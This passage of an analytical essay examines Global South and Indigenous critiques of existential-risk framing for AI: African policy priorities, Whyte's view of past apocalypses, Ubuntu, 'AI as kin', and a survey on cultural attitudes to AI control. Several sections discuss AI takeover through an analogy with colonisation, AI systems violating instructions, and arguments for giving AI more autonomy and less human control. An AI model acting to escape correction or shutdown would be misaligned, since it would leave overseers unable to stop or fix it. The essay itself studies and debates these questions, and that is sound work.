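They also suggest that Southern governments might resist efforts to slow highly capable AI if they came to see it as crucial to their development. The New Delhi declaration comes close to this view, with its claim that wide adoption has "unprecedented potential to drive economic and social development".

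Abungu, Malonza and Adan put the risk of an AI catastrophe first, but they also object to who runs the field and which countries it studies. They direct this criticism at researchers who share their fears. They found that work on preventing an AI catastrophe dealt almost entirely with the United States, China and Europe. As an example, they cite a recruitment round in which Open Philanthropy, then the field's leading funder, preferred policy candidates who specialized in America, the EU, Britain or China.

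*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) describes six dangers for poorer countries. AI could automate the cheap labour their exports depend on, make wars deadlier, help dictators stay in power, manipulate people on a large scale and spread Western values at the expense of local cultures. It could also pursue goals its makers never intended and kill a great many people, possibly everyone. The paper discusses this last danger most briefly, though it is the one most survival-first writers have in mind.

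They make two relevant points about extinction and mass death. The first is that extinction would conflict with the care for future generations in many Southern communities' traditions. If so, concern for the distant future isn't limited to longtermists in Oxford, but the paper supports the point with only one example, from southern Africa.

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues also argue that mass deaths in the Global South would be particularly unjust if they came from technology that rich countries had developed mainly for their own benefit. Suppose a company in California accepts a 1% chance of causing a global disaster in return for enormous profits. People in Malawi face the same risk or worse, but few of them would receive any of the profits. Someone who cares about fairness between countries could therefore demand that rich countries slow AI development.

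In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) combine this concern with the complaint about rich countries' priorities. They argue that everyone faces the risks of frontier AI but some places will suffer more. Their definition of AI safety includes existential risk, but their examples are more local, such as the bots and AI-altered audio clips that inflamed ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 election. They worry that influential governments will concentrate on technical safety and overlook economic harm, to which African countries are especially exposed.

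Only 26.8% of the African states for which they had data showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI, and the continent had no AI safety institute. Their action plan would:

- put the human rights of the people most exposed to economic harm first in policy;
- create an African AI Safety Institute;
- improve public understanding of AI;
- set up an early warning system, with tests in more than 25 African languages;
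- hold an annual African Union forum on AI safety and security.

Few people who put present harms first would object to most of this, and it would also give African governments some of the expertise they need to judge warnings of catastrophe for themselves.

A sceptic might say that some of these scholars got their priorities from the institutions behind survival-first framing. Cecil Abungu is affiliated with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Sumaya Nur Adan with an AI governance programme at Oxford. These ties make their papers weaker evidence that people in different parts of the world have reached the same fears independently. But Pant teaches at King's College London, and nobody attributes his scepticism to Britain on that basis. These scholars' arguments about injustice and exposure should be judged on their merits.

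### Who would suffer most

Human extinction would kill people in every country. The claim that poorer countries have more at stake is about disasters that leave survivors, in which a country's wealth and institutions could make a great difference.

Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, argue that states with fewer resources will find it harder to absorb large shocks. They cite a 2022 ransomware attack that hit more than 20 government agencies in Costa Rica and cost the country about 2.4% of its annual output. The same share of US output would be around $700 billion.

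Costa Rica could at least look to other countries for help. After a global disaster, the countries that usually send money, doctors and equipment would need them at home, and a government that depends on imported medicine or food would be in serious trouble.

Weak institutions would add to the damage. Segun and colleagues write that false stories led people to refuse treatment and attack health workers during an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo between 2018 and 2020. The response to an engineered pandemic might meet the same distrust, and AI has made false stories much easier to produce. In 2024 Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI in its own society. A regulator that hasn't done this would be poorly placed to notice a dangerous system early.

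These are good reasons to expect greater vulnerability, but they don't measure how well countries would recover from a global catastrophe. Poorer places might do better in some disasters. If an AI-assisted attack shut down power grids for months, a farming village that had never had electricity could cope better than a city like Frankfurt. Costa Rica was vulnerable to ransomware partly because so much of its government depended on computers.

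Poorer countries will therefore probably become more exposed to AI failures and attacks as they adopt the technology. Wiaterek and colleagues conclude that lasting development requires safety. They cite M-PESA, a Kenyan mobile payment service that spread widely partly because people trusted its security. This argument might appeal to a finance minister who is not concerned about human extinction. However, it mostly supports better cybersecurity and local testing, which would do little to stop a foreign company from losing control of a frontier model.

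### What African governments have put first

The most direct evidence on African governments' priorities comes from Iluobe and Selvan's *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026). They collected 35 speeches, press releases and public statements on AI that ten African governments and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026. They also examined the AI strategies or policy frameworks of 13 countries and the Union. There were too few documents for a reliable statistical analysis, so they read each one in full and rated its tone and its emphasis on development and safety.

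All 14 strategies received the highest rating for development. Ratings for safety varied much more.

| Emphasis on safety | Strategies |
|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria |
| Medium to high | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, African Union |
| Medium | South Africa |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia |

Ethiopia's AI strategy scored fairly well on safety, but its public statements scored low. Its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI." Iluobe and Selvan classed Ethiopia, Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire and Uganda as "development champions", whose leaders talk mainly about growth and investment. South Africa, Kenya, Morocco and the African Union gave more weight to ethics and regulation.

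When governments did discuss danger, they mostly meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and lost jobs. Iluobe and Selvan found little sustained discussion of other, "structural" dangers, including the concentration of power, weaker human oversight, and advanced systems that pursue goals harmful to people.

One explanation is that governments short of schools and hospitals have more urgent needs than AI safety. The Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu has argued that Africa shouldn't talk about AI while people there lack electricity. Iluobe and Selvan accept that scarcity is part of the explanation, but point out that surveillance and disinformation are already causing harm in Africa. They also think technology companies influence which issues governments treat as urgent, so a government's stated priorities don't simply reflect its people's needs.

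Iluobe and Selvan's study has some limits. They don't report checking whether a second reader would have rated the documents the same way, and they left out some material because of language. Official documents don't show how much governments spend or what they enforce, and speakers at an investment conference naturally dwell on growth. Most African states have no AI strategy, so the sample consists of the more engaged governments. Iluobe and Selvan suspect that the others pay even less attention to safety.

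Their category of structural danger may also hide some agreement. It includes dependence on foreign technology, which they say gets little attention, yet they report that Kenya's strategy discusses "data colonialism" and the power of platforms. The South Centre's statement is also largely about dependence. Many Southern officials seem to worry that a few companies or countries will gain lasting power over everyone else, but they describe this as a loss of sovereignty and seldom connect it with machines that escape human control.

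Iluobe and Selvan want governments to pay much more attention to structural dangers, and they thank participants at an effective altruism conference for inspiring some of their ideas. Their study is good evidence that African governments rank development first, but it doesn't settle whether those governments are wrong to do so. A health minister who expects AI to save thousands of children soon, and doubts that the ministry can influence a laboratory in San Francisco, may be sensible to put development first.

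Government speeches can't show what ordinary people want, because a government might be speaking for its citizens, for its technology industry or for a president who wants better surveillance. Surveys are a better guide to public opinion.

### A say over the risk

Delegations from 163 countries attended the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). The co-chairs' summary stressed that developing countries need the capacity to build, shape and govern AI as well as access to it.

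The meeting began with the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The panel's 40 experts come from every region, and its co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. According to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, the panel found "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". Chatham House reports that the panel also covered bias, AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and the environmental harm from AI.

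A body with members from all over the world thus still raised the concern about losing control of AI, though as one subject among several. Bengio also leads the scientific review that began at Bletchley, so the two bodies aren't independent. Still, it is hard to argue that only experts from rich countries take the danger seriously.

Hardly anyone in this dispute denies that survival matters. The disagreement is partly about priorities. Most of the governments studied put development first, and several Southern scholars think this leaves their countries exposed. The dispute is also about who decides, though on this the two sides largely agree. The South Centre demands that developing countries help set standards, safety approaches and evaluation methods. Abungu and Adan want Southern governments to have more influence over frontier AI because they fear a catastrophe.

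Adan sets out the case for leaving most countries out at first. Small groups agree faster, most of the danger comes from a few countries, and others can adopt the rules later, as more than 130 did with a minimum corporate tax that began in the OECD and G20. She replies that AI abilities spread, so a single country that lets people publish tools for designing biological weapons could endanger everyone. Governments that had no part in writing the rules may also refuse to follow them, especially if the rules seem designed to keep technology from them. If she is right, someone who cares only about survival should want poorer countries to help write the rules from early on.

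If governments in the Global South had more say over AI policy, they might demand cheaper access and fewer restrictions, as the New Delhi declaration suggests, or they might refuse to let foreign companies risk their citizens' lives. They can do little of either through the UN at present, because its dialogue on AI cannot bind the United States or China, as Chatham House points out.

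## Indigenous claims that the apocalypse has already happened

The UN's dialogue on AI is mainly a meeting of governments, which leaves little room for peoples who live under a government they never chose. Many Indigenous peoples live inside rich countries, such as the United States and Canada, that once tried to break up their societies. Some of their writers object to the agenda and also reject the assumption that catastrophe lies in the future, because in their view their peoples have already lived through the end of the world.

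Most of this literature is about climate change, and only a few of the writers mention AI. But many of the same arguments apply to existential-risk framing in AI, which also places the worst disaster in the future and treats humanity as its victim.

### How a world can end while people survive

Kyle Whyte, a philosopher and member of the Citizen Potawatomi Nation, gives the best-known version of the argument. In *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene* (Whyte, 2018), he criticizes stories that present climate change as a coming dystopia. His reasoning has four main steps.

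1. Colonialism has already put Indigenous peoples through what others fear from climate change, including collapsed ecosystems, forced relocation and the break-up of cultures.
2. Some Indigenous people therefore live today in what their ancestors would have considered a dystopia.
3. A story in which a stable world is about to fall into crisis leaves this out, along with colonialism's part in causing the crisis.
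4. People should therefore respond by repairing relationships, with guidance from their ancestors and descendants, and not out of dread.

Whyte's main example is his own people, the Potawatomi. In the nineteenth century the United States forced some of them to move from the Great Lakes to what are now Kansas and Oklahoma. In a shorter essay, Whyte (2018) puts the distance at about 1,000 miles and says they had to adjust quickly to a different climate and ecosystem and lost their relationships with hundreds of species. Settlers later took much of their new land, and boarding schools cut children off from their history and languages.

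After the Potawatomi left the Great Lakes, a family in Kansas could no longer gather or hunt the region's plants and animals, or teach its children how, even though those species had not died out. Whyte, who has often discussed the comparison with Preston Hardison, a policy analyst for the Tulalip Tribes, writes that for many Indigenous peoples, losing access to an important species is much like that species going extinct. In this sense, a people's world can end even though many of its members survive and have grandchildren.

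As an alternative to dread, Whyte suggests imagining a conversation in which ancestors and descendants comment on the present. The Anishinaabe, a group of peoples that includes the Potawatomi, have a word, *aanikoobijigan*, that means both. Whyte doubts that lost species or customs would upset the ancestors most, and thinks they would be more surprised by the low standing of women and the lack of consent and trust between peoples. He admits that this is speculation and that the ancestors had flaws.

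The Menominee of Wisconsin show what repair can look like. They once moved with the seasons across a region of 10 million acres, until the United States confined them to a reservation about one-fiftieth the size. There they built a timber business that keeps the forest diverse and healthy, and they brought back the sturgeon that settlers' development had driven out. Both efforts gave the Menominee more control over their present circumstances, without restoring the world they had lost.

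Whyte calls fear of ecological catastrophe "warranted" and has helped many tribes prepare for climate change, but he objects that people describe the danger without its history. For example, some Arctic and Gulf Coast communities face relocation from rising seas only because the United States earlier made them give up a more mobile way of life and settle on small islands.

### White visions of the apocalypse

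Audra Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury make a similar criticism of writing about human extinction in a 2020 article on "white apocalyptic visions". According to Davidson's *The Apocalypse from Below* (2024), they argue that talk of the end of the world often presents the fears of prosperous people in the global North as everyone's.

Mitchell and Chaudhury's targets include the economist Robin Hanson, who wrote a chapter on extinction for a 2008 book on global catastrophic risks. Hanson considered how about a hundred survivors of a disaster might rebuild civilization. Because a group that small couldn't run an industrial society, he suggested stocking an underground refuge with "real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers" disciplined enough to wait until it was safe to come out. Mitchell and Chaudhury accused him of proposing to imprison and enslave people of colour so that whiteness could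 regenerate.

In *Bizarre Accusations*, Hanson replies that he meant to hire such people with their consent, as a hiker might hire a guide. He adds that he didn't care about the survivors' race, and asks how a world repopulated by people of colour would promote whiteness. He is right about the passage. It mentions neither force nor race, and "disciplined" most naturally means patient.

A milder and more convincing criticism is that Hanson doesn't consider that living hunter-gatherers might want to rebuild something different. His survivors would retrace the path from foraging to farming to industry, and hunter-gatherers would supply the skills for an early stage of somebody else's recovery. Whyte makes a related complaint about environmentalists who treat Indigenous peoples as survivors of an earlier age who can teach the rest of humanity how to save itself.

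Kim TallBear, a scholar of Indigenous studies and citizen of the Sisseton-Wahpeton Oyate in South Dakota, argued in a lecture on the environmental crisis that the present is "not quite everyone's apocalypse" because some peoples have already survived one (*A Sharpening of the Already Present*, 2020). *Sharpening our moral clarity* (2022) quotes her as saying that the policies the United States first used against Indigenous and Black people, and then abroad, are now reaching a wider part of its own population. If so, the people whom a government or company has already harmed are often the first to know what it might do to others.

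TallBear also wants to widen the idea of genocide to include animals and other beings whose lives are bound up with human lives. That would change the debate much more than adding Indigenous people to the list of victims, because survival-first framing is about humans. Some Indigenous thinkers would extend kinship even to machines.

### From climate change to AI

B. L. Blanchard, a novelist and lawyer from the Sault Ste. Marie Tribe of Chippewa Indians, published *Native American histories show rebuilding is possible — and necessary — after catastrophe* in Vox in March 2023, the month of the pause letter. The essay lists AI with climate change and nuclear war among the things people fear will end the world. Blanchard contrasts this fear with the medicine wheel, an Anishinaabe model of time as a cycle of creation, destruction and re-creation. Her family kept its land in Michigan by agreeing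 to give up communal farming. The government took what was left over and sold it to white settlers, but the family still fishes the same lakes.

Blanchard objects to "doomerism" mainly because it stops at the disaster and excuses people from imagining what comes afterwards. She thinks something new will always be built on what is destroyed. This is encouraging for anyone facing a collapse with survivors, but it doesn't apply to extinction, which leaves no one to rebuild. Blanchard accepts that humans will be gone one day and finds some comfort in how small we are, but a parent who thinks AI may kill everyone within ten years is unlikely to share that comfort.

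But Blanchard's tradition also gives a reason to prevent extinction. She describes a rule of judging decisions by their effects over seven generations, or about 175 years at 25 years each. In another version, the seven are three generations of ancestors, one's own, and three to come. Either version gives people living a century from now a strong claim on us without counting the 10¹⁶ possible people of longtermist arguments. Extinction would also end the conversation with descendants that Whyte recommends.

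Hēmi Whaanga, a Māori scholar, is more worried about what AI will do to peoples who survive it. In *AI: A New (R)Evolution or the New Colonizer for Indigenous Peoples?*, republished by the Stanford Humanities Center, he takes up a question his colleague Rangi Matamua asked at a meeting of Māori experts. Whaanga cites an estimate that at least half the world's languages may die out by the end of the century, and asks whether AI will speed up the loss. He also thinks AI could benefit Indigenous knowledge and languages if Indigenous people help shape it. He reviewed the many codes of AI principles and found that they seldom discussed Indigenous rights.

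Syed Mustafa Ali makes a much more hostile argument in *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk", or The Entangled Apocalypticism of Artificial Intelligence*. He says that talk of existential risk from AI is tied to white people's anxiety about losing their dominance, and that it should be understood as a strategy, "albeit perhaps merely rhetorical", for keeping that dominance. This might explain why some stories of machine rebellion appeal to some audiences, but as a general explanation it does not easily account for the Chinese scientists who signed the extinction statement or the African researchers who fear an AI catastrophe. It also does not settle whether AI is dangerous.

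### Is the threat unprecedented?

People who fear AI often describe the danger as entirely new. In *Against Crisis Epistemology*, Whyte (2020) distrusts such descriptions because colonisers have often defended their actions as necessary responses to a crisis. When people believe their situation has no precedent, they can easily set aside ordinary rules and the experience of those who have suffered before. For example, a government might take tribal land for a data centre on the grounds that a rival country must not build superintelligence first. The minister responsible might think the situation was unprecedented, even though the tribe had heard similar justifications before.

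Whyte's claim that climate change is "bad, but not unprecedented" does not simply extend to human extinction. He writes that he has not seen a settler American or Canadian imagine a climate future more ecologically dire than what Indigenous peoples have already endured. Extinction would be worse than that for everyone, including Indigenous peoples, because it would destroy whatever they have rebuilt.

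A disaster can have a new outcome but come about in a similar way to earlier ones. Colonisation is evidence of what a more powerful group can do to others. Whyte cites the loss of 50 million Indigenous people in the Americas, roughly a tenth of the world's population at the time. Davidson notes that if an apocalypse has happened once, there is no reason it couldn't happen again. Someone who dismisses an AI takeover as science fiction should at least explain why humanity as a whole would be safer than those peoples were.

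The history of the Great Lakes also suggests how such a change might happen. According to Whyte, for centuries colonists could not dominate the Anishinaabe and their allies, and would have thought it fantasy that their descendants one day would. The Anishinaabe were used to making newcomers into kin, with duties on both sides, and were probably surprised when American settlers acted as if the land were already theirs and they did not need such ties. The United States has also failed to honour treaties it signed. People who hope to control advanced AI by training it to keep its promises could learn from this that an agreement offers little protection once the stronger side can ignore it.

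The analogy between colonisation and AI takeover has limits. European colonists wanted land, and the diseases they carried caused a large share of the deaths. Colonisation can show that a more powerful group is able to take over, but not that AI systems would want to. Thorstad found the same gap in arguments about power-seeking.

The analogy can also support different remedies, depending on who the coloniser is. In the takeover story, AI systems are the colonisers and all humans are the colonised. Whaanga's examples include Cambridge Analytica, a firm that took the Facebook data of millions of people for political advertising. There, the threat comes from people who use technology to gain power over others. Better control of AI systems would help against a takeover, but it could make such people more powerful. Anyone who uses the fate of Indigenous peoples as a warning while ignoring the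 treaty claims of Indigenous people alive now treats them much as Whyte says environmentalists treat them.

### Humanity as a single victim

Statements about extinction usually name humanity as the victim. Scholars whom Whyte cites argue that stories of a universal human weakness can hide who caused a disaster. "Humanity is changing the climate" implies that an oil executive and a subsistence farmer are equally responsible. "Humanity is building superintelligence" would be even more misleading, since most people are not building it and nobody asked them whether it should be built.

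If AI killed everyone, however, all of humanity would be the victim, including both a Potawatomi teacher and the head of an AI company. Defenders of survival-first framing can therefore say that a few companies, rather than humanity as a whole, are endangering everyone, as many Indigenous critics would expect them to say.

The word "humanity" obscures more of the differences between peoples when a disaster leaves survivors. An AI-assisted pandemic might kill people in every country but spare most of those who could isolate themselves and get good medical care. A small people whose elders died would lose many of the speakers who could teach its language, while a large country would have millions left. The same percentage of deaths could be a terrible setback for the country but end the small people's world. Carey argues in *What is the plural of Apocalypse* that the end of *a* world is always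 the end of *the* world for those who lose it.

### Counting peoples as well as bodies

Suppose a government can fund only one of two health programmes. The first would save 10,000 people scattered across a large country, and the second would save all 5,000 members of a people who are the last speakers of their language. Counting lives favours the first by two to one. That may still be the right choice, but the count leaves out the loss of a people and their language.

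If boarding schools had kept every child alive and healthy while stamping out their languages, a count of deaths would show no harm. According to The Good Robot's *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*, Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods object that existential-risk thinking assumes genocides matter less than mass extinctions. Bostrom gives their objection some support by classifying genocide as a local disaster.

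Bostrom counts even disasters with survivors as terminal if they "permanently and drastically curtail" humanity's potential. Whyte describes his Potawatomi ancestors looking at the present and seeing societies with "dramatically curtailed collective agency". His idea is close to Bostrom's but applies to a people rather than the species. Someone who thinks humanity could lose nearly everything while its members live on has little reason to deny that the same could happen to the Potawatomi.

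Bostrom and Whyte differ over whether the catastrophe is permanent. Bostrom's existential catastrophes can never be undone, but Whyte objects to stories that portray Indigenous peoples as the last of their kind and about to vanish. He insists that an apocalypse happened and that the people who went through it have a future. Treating every lost world as lost forever would therefore repeat one of the mistakes he criticizes.

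It is also hard to say when a people's world has ended, because cultures change all the time. Whyte describes Anishinaabe history as one of constant movement, with several homelands and a government that changed with the seasons. On his account, a people need not preserve its old customs exactly, but it must be able to direct how it changes. A community that chooses to teach its children in English still has that ability, but it loses it if the state takes the children away.

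A wider definition of catastrophe could therefore include surviving peoples' loss of self-government as well as human extinction. Self-government matters for AI because developers could keep perfect control of their systems and still use them to run other people's schools, courts and media. This definition would not settle how many lives a language is worth, and an official with a limited budget would still have to choose. But the official would have to count a people's loss of independence as a loss.

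Indigenous writers can mourn a past apocalypse and still try to prevent a future one. Steven Charleston, a Choctaw writer and former Episcopal bishop, called his book *We Survived the End of the World*. In an excerpt, Charleston (2023) writes that people can still avert an environmental apocalypse if they act now.

### Who may speak of the end of the world

Critics of colonialism disagree about whether talk of apocalypse helps. Some think it leads to authoritarian politics, since people who expect the end of the world may accept surveillance or military action to prevent it. Davidson takes this danger seriously but defends some apocalyptic movements by analogy with just wars. He thinks people should judge warnings of the end of the world as they judge wars, by their causes, conduct and aims.

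Davidson distinguishes between apocalypses "from below" and "from above". Imagining the end of the existing order can help the people it excludes explain their situation and see new possibilities. His examples include Nat Turner's slave revolt of 1831 and a story by W. E. B. Du Bois in which a comet destroys New York, ending the rules that kept a Black man out of a fine restaurant. He argues that when powerful people predict the end of the world, they hide the choices they still have. He cites Silicon Valley billionaires who say that escaping into bunkers or space colonies is the only way to survive dangers such as misaligned AI.

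This is a good objection to someone who helps build a dangerous technology and then describes it as unstoppable. It is less useful for judging the warning, which may be right or wrong whoever gives it. Many people who worry about AI fit neither category. A schoolteacher in Ohio who fears superintelligence may not be oppressed in Davidson's sense, but she has almost no influence over the companies developing it.

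Davidson also discusses rules of conduct that would apply to anyone. He draws on the political theorist Alison McQueen, who defends using images of catastrophe to help people imagine a danger so they can prevent it, while leaving the choice of remedy open. The 2023 extinction statement meets that standard fairly well, since it proposes no policy. A campaign would fail to meet it if it insisted on one remedy and treated objections as suicidal.

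Chipato and Chandler (2023), in *After the end of the world*, criticize the argument that the apocalypse has already happened. They fear that placing catastrophe in the past and celebrating those who "live on" makes the present seem natural. If oppressed peoples have become so good at adapting, a government might conclude that they can adapt to the next disaster too. Chipato and Chandler compare this to romanticizing working-class culture, which Marxists refused to do because they wanted to abolish the conditions that produced it. They would rather reject the present world, which they regard as founded on hostility to Black people, than look within it for models of a better one.

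Their warning applies to parts of Blanchard's essay, where destruction and rebuilding can sound like a law of nature. It applies less to Whyte, who wants the United States and Canada to honour treaties and respect Indigenous self-government, and praises the Lummi Nation for acting to block a coal terminal near a sacred site. Chipato and Chandler deliberately offer no picture of the future, so it is hard to tell what they would want people to do about AI. Whyte would be more helpful to a tribal council deciding this year whether to allow a data centre on its land.

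## The charge that human control is a culturally specific ideal of mastery

Some Indigenous critics distrust the demand that humans stay in control of AI. Together with several philosophers, they argue that it assumes a particular idea of a person, as a rational individual who stands apart from the surrounding world and rules over it. Someone with this idea will tend to see everything non-human as either a tool or a rival, and so to see an AI system that stops being a tool as a threat. These critics, like many other Indigenous critics, do want more control of the kind a tribal council exercises when it decides whether to allow a data centre on its land.

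If people in other cultures see themselves differently, they may want something other than control over powerful machines. An international agreement to keep humans in control could then impose one culture's ideal on the rest.

### Masters and machines

The Australian philosopher Val Plumwood made the general argument in *Feminism and the Mastery of Nature* (1993). In her account, Western thought has often divided the world into pairs, such as reason and nature, mind and body, or master and slave, and ranked the first of each above the second. The master relies on those below him for food, labour and care but treats this reliance as unimportant and denies that they have purposes of their own. Plumwood thought this pattern helped people justify exploiting women, colonised peoples and the natural world.

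Mastery over machines is less clearly wrong. A slaveholder ignores the interests of a person with a life of her own, but a dishwasher has no interests to ignore. Plumwood's argument applies directly to AI only if AI systems have interests, or if people who get used to commanding humanlike machines start to treat one another the same way.

In a 2015 article, "The tragedy of the master", the Belgian philosopher of technology Mark Coeckelbergh warned that mastery can harm the master. He borrowed Hegel's story of a master who lets a slave do all the work, comes to depend on the slave and loses touch with the world. People who automate everything may become vulnerable and alienated in the same way. Coeckelbergh also questioned whether anyone should think about machines in terms of masters and slaves at all. His warning about dependence is useful for safety policy because a hospital, for example,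 might keep the legal right to overrule its diagnostic program but no longer employ any doctors who could tell when the program was wrong.

Sabelo Mhlambi, a researcher at Harvard, traces the problem to a Western idea of personhood as rationality. In the abstract of a talk at the University of Toronto, he follows this idea from the logic machines of the medieval philosopher Ramon Llull to Alan Turing's "thinking machines" and modern AI. He argues that reasoning without the context that comes from knowing other people leads to discrimination. As an alternative, he proposes Ubuntu, a philosophy from sub-Saharan Africa that defines people by their relationships. He argues that the harms of automated decisions are fundamentally violations of this relational personhood, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020).

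Yilma (2025) explains in *Ethics of AI in Africa* that under Ubuntu, "a person is a person through others" and must actively seek harmony with the community, which puts more weight on duties than on rights. Suppose a bank's program refuses a woman a loan because of where she lives. Someone who thinks in terms of individual rights might object that the bank never considered her record. A follower of Mhlambi might add that nobody with any responsibility towards her took part in the decision.

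Mhlambi is therefore complaining that machines have too much control over people, and his remedy would involve people more. In an interview that the Berkman Klein Center quotes, he accepts that an Ubuntu approach will often slow AI development, because finding fairness and consensus takes time. Supporters of the 2023 pause letter would have little reason to object to that delay.

Yilma doubts that Ubuntu can serve as Africa's answer to Western AI ethics. The popular saying about becoming a person through others dates only from the early 1990s, and the meaning of Ubuntu varies even within southern Africa. South Africa mentioned Ubuntu in its interim constitution but left it out of the final one. Yilma examined five national AI strategies and found that only Benin's reflects Ubuntu, and only indirectly. Yilma also sees no obvious way for a developer to turn the saying into a design. These objections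 make it hard to claim that Africans in general think about AI this way, though they don't refute Mhlambi's argument.

### AI as kin

In *Making Kin with the Machines*, Lewis, Arista and colleagues (2018) reject mastery more completely. They were replying to an essay by the technologist Joi Ito, who had criticised the belief that computers can model and solve everything. They thought Ito's view was still too narrow because it put human flourishing first. Many Indigenous traditions have ways of relating to animals, plants and stones as kin, and Lewis and colleagues propose extending this kinship to AI, so that people treat AI systems "not as mere tools, or worse, slaves to their creators". They say they don't speak for their communities, let alone for Indigenous peoples in general.

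Three of the four draw on their own traditions. Noelani Arista uses the Hawaiian idea of *pono*, a balance judged by the health of land and people together. She argues that treating AI as a slave that enriches its developers upsets this balance among humans as well as between humans and AI. Suzanne Kite, drawing on Lakota philosophy, criticises what the philosopher Jim Cheney called an "epistemology of control", which treats people and everything else as resources to exploit. She also points out that AI is made partly from minerals, so a relationship with AI includes one with the mines they came from.

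Archer Pechawis, who is Plains Cree, writes that he fears anonymous superintelligences working for governments and corporations, and isn't worried about rogue ones destroying humanity. The ones he fears would act on the values that led to the genocide of Indigenous peoples, with even less public accountability than their creators. Because these machines would do what their owners want, better control by the owners would make things worse, although control by the public might help. He wrote this when he and his co-authors thought human-level AI was a long way off, and someone who shares his values might worry more about rogue systems today.

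Pechawis also tested the idea of kinship on his friends at a dinner party in early 2018. Most of the guests, who came from several Indigenous nations, opposed accepting AI as kin, some vehemently. One wrote afterwards that AI had already developed as an "exploitative, capitalist technology". Keith Goulet, a Cree language keeper, said he would accept an AI into his circle of kinship, but qualified this by saying that he would naturally treat a baby giraffe differently from his baby grandchild.

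One dinner party is limited evidence, but it shows that people from a culture with a wide idea of kinship don't necessarily regard machines as kin. Some African critics are also wary of close ties with technology. Nhemachena, Hlabangane and Kaundjua fear that internet-connected devices will expose Africans to "remote control and mind manipulation", and compare the extraction of their data with colonialism. A company that wanted people to confide in its chatbot would welcome their thinking of it as family.

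### What three groups of people wanted

Philosophers can show that another view of control is possible, but not how many people hold it. In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) surveyed European Americans, African Americans and people in China, using a distinction from cultural psychology between two models of the self. People with an "independent" model see themselves as separate individuals who act on their surroundings, while those with an "interdependent" model see themselves as connected to their surroundings and adjust to them. Earlier research had found the independent model more common among European Americans, the interdependent model more common in China, and a mixture of the two among African Americans.

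A pilot survey tested this assumption with 131 European Americans, 121 African Americans and 121 Chinese. Each participant chose one of seven pictures in which arrows showed how strongly a person and the environment should ideally influence each other. Chinese participants wanted the environment to have more influence than the other two groups did.

In the main survey, 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese each read about one imaginary AI system, which managed a home, looked after people's wellbeing, helped a team, taught, protected wildlife or detected faults in a factory. Participants rated how important it was for people to control what the system did and to feel connected with it. They also made nine choices between an AI with less capacity to influence people and one with more. The last column below gives the share of the variation in answers that group membership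 accounts for.

| Question | Scale | European American | African American | Chinese | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should the person influence the environment more than the reverse? (pilot) | 1–7 | 4.47 | 4.20 | 3.62 | 7% |
| How important is control over AI? | 1–5 | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 | 5% |
| How important is connection with AI? | 1–5 | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 | 17% |
| Should AI have more capacity to influence? | 1–2 | 1.24 | 1.36 | 1.68 | 33% |

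The gap between Chinese and European American respondents was about half a standard deviation for control and more than twice that for connection. Their choices differed even more. The averages imply that about 76% of Chinese respondents but only 28% of European Americans preferred an AI with autonomy to one with little. About 52% of Chinese respondents wanted an AI that interacts with people on its own terms, compared with 20% of each American group.

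These results support the claim that enthusiasm for controlling AI varies with culture, but give little support to the idea that control is a Western preoccupation. Chinese participants' average rating for control was still well above the middle of the scale and almost the same as their average for connection. African Americans cared about control roughly as much as European Americans did, but wanted significantly more connection. Across all three groups, people who valued control more tended to value connection less, but the correlation was weak (−0.24), and many people evidently want both.

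The survey also doesn't show what people want from AI that could cause a catastrophe. A father may like the idea of a chatty, independent tutor for his daughter and still want someone to be able to shut down a system that can design viruses. The question about control didn't distinguish between setting a system's goals, supervising its work and switching it off. Respondents answered in English or Simplified Chinese, and "control" may have meant slightly different things in the two languages.

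The samples were small and differed in more than culture. About 70% of the Chinese respondents in the main survey were men, compared with 46% of the European Americans, and the Chinese respondents were nearly nine years younger on average. The cultural differences remained when Ge and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI, but they didn't adjust for education. Other research, reviewed in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), found that being male, young and highly educated was strongly associated with favourable attitudes to AI, while national culture mattered less. A third of the Chinese recruits also failed the attention checks, though including them didn't change the results.

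Ge and colleagues call their findings preliminary. Two years later, *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* still described direct cross-cultural studies of what people want as scarce. The closest support comes from *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), which found that the further people's culture was from that of the United States, the more humanlike they wanted AI to be. This fits the result about connection but doesn't replicate the result about control, because someone can want a machine to seem human and still want to keep the power to stop it.

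*Humanlike AI Design* also offers some evidence on whether connection is safe. Making an AI more humanlike had no significant effect on trust overall, although it raised trust, engagement and emotional connection in some groups. The conversations were mundane and the study recorded only immediate reactions, so it can't show what years of attachment to a persuasive system would do. Ge and colleagues suggest experimenting with AI that has "needs" of its own, to make the relationship more equal, but people may find it harder to overrule a machine they feel sorry for.

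### Correction, dominion and self-government

Much of this dispute comes from using "control" for three different things.

| Meaning | Example | What the critics think of it | Does preventing an AI catastrophe require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction: people can notice a system's faults and fix or stop it | A hospital suspends a program that misjudges patients | Few object, and several ask for more | Yes, at least while nobody can be sure how a system will behave |
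| Dominion: AI exists only to serve, and its owners owe it nothing | A company treats whatever it builds as property, even if it turns out to be conscious | This is their main target | No |
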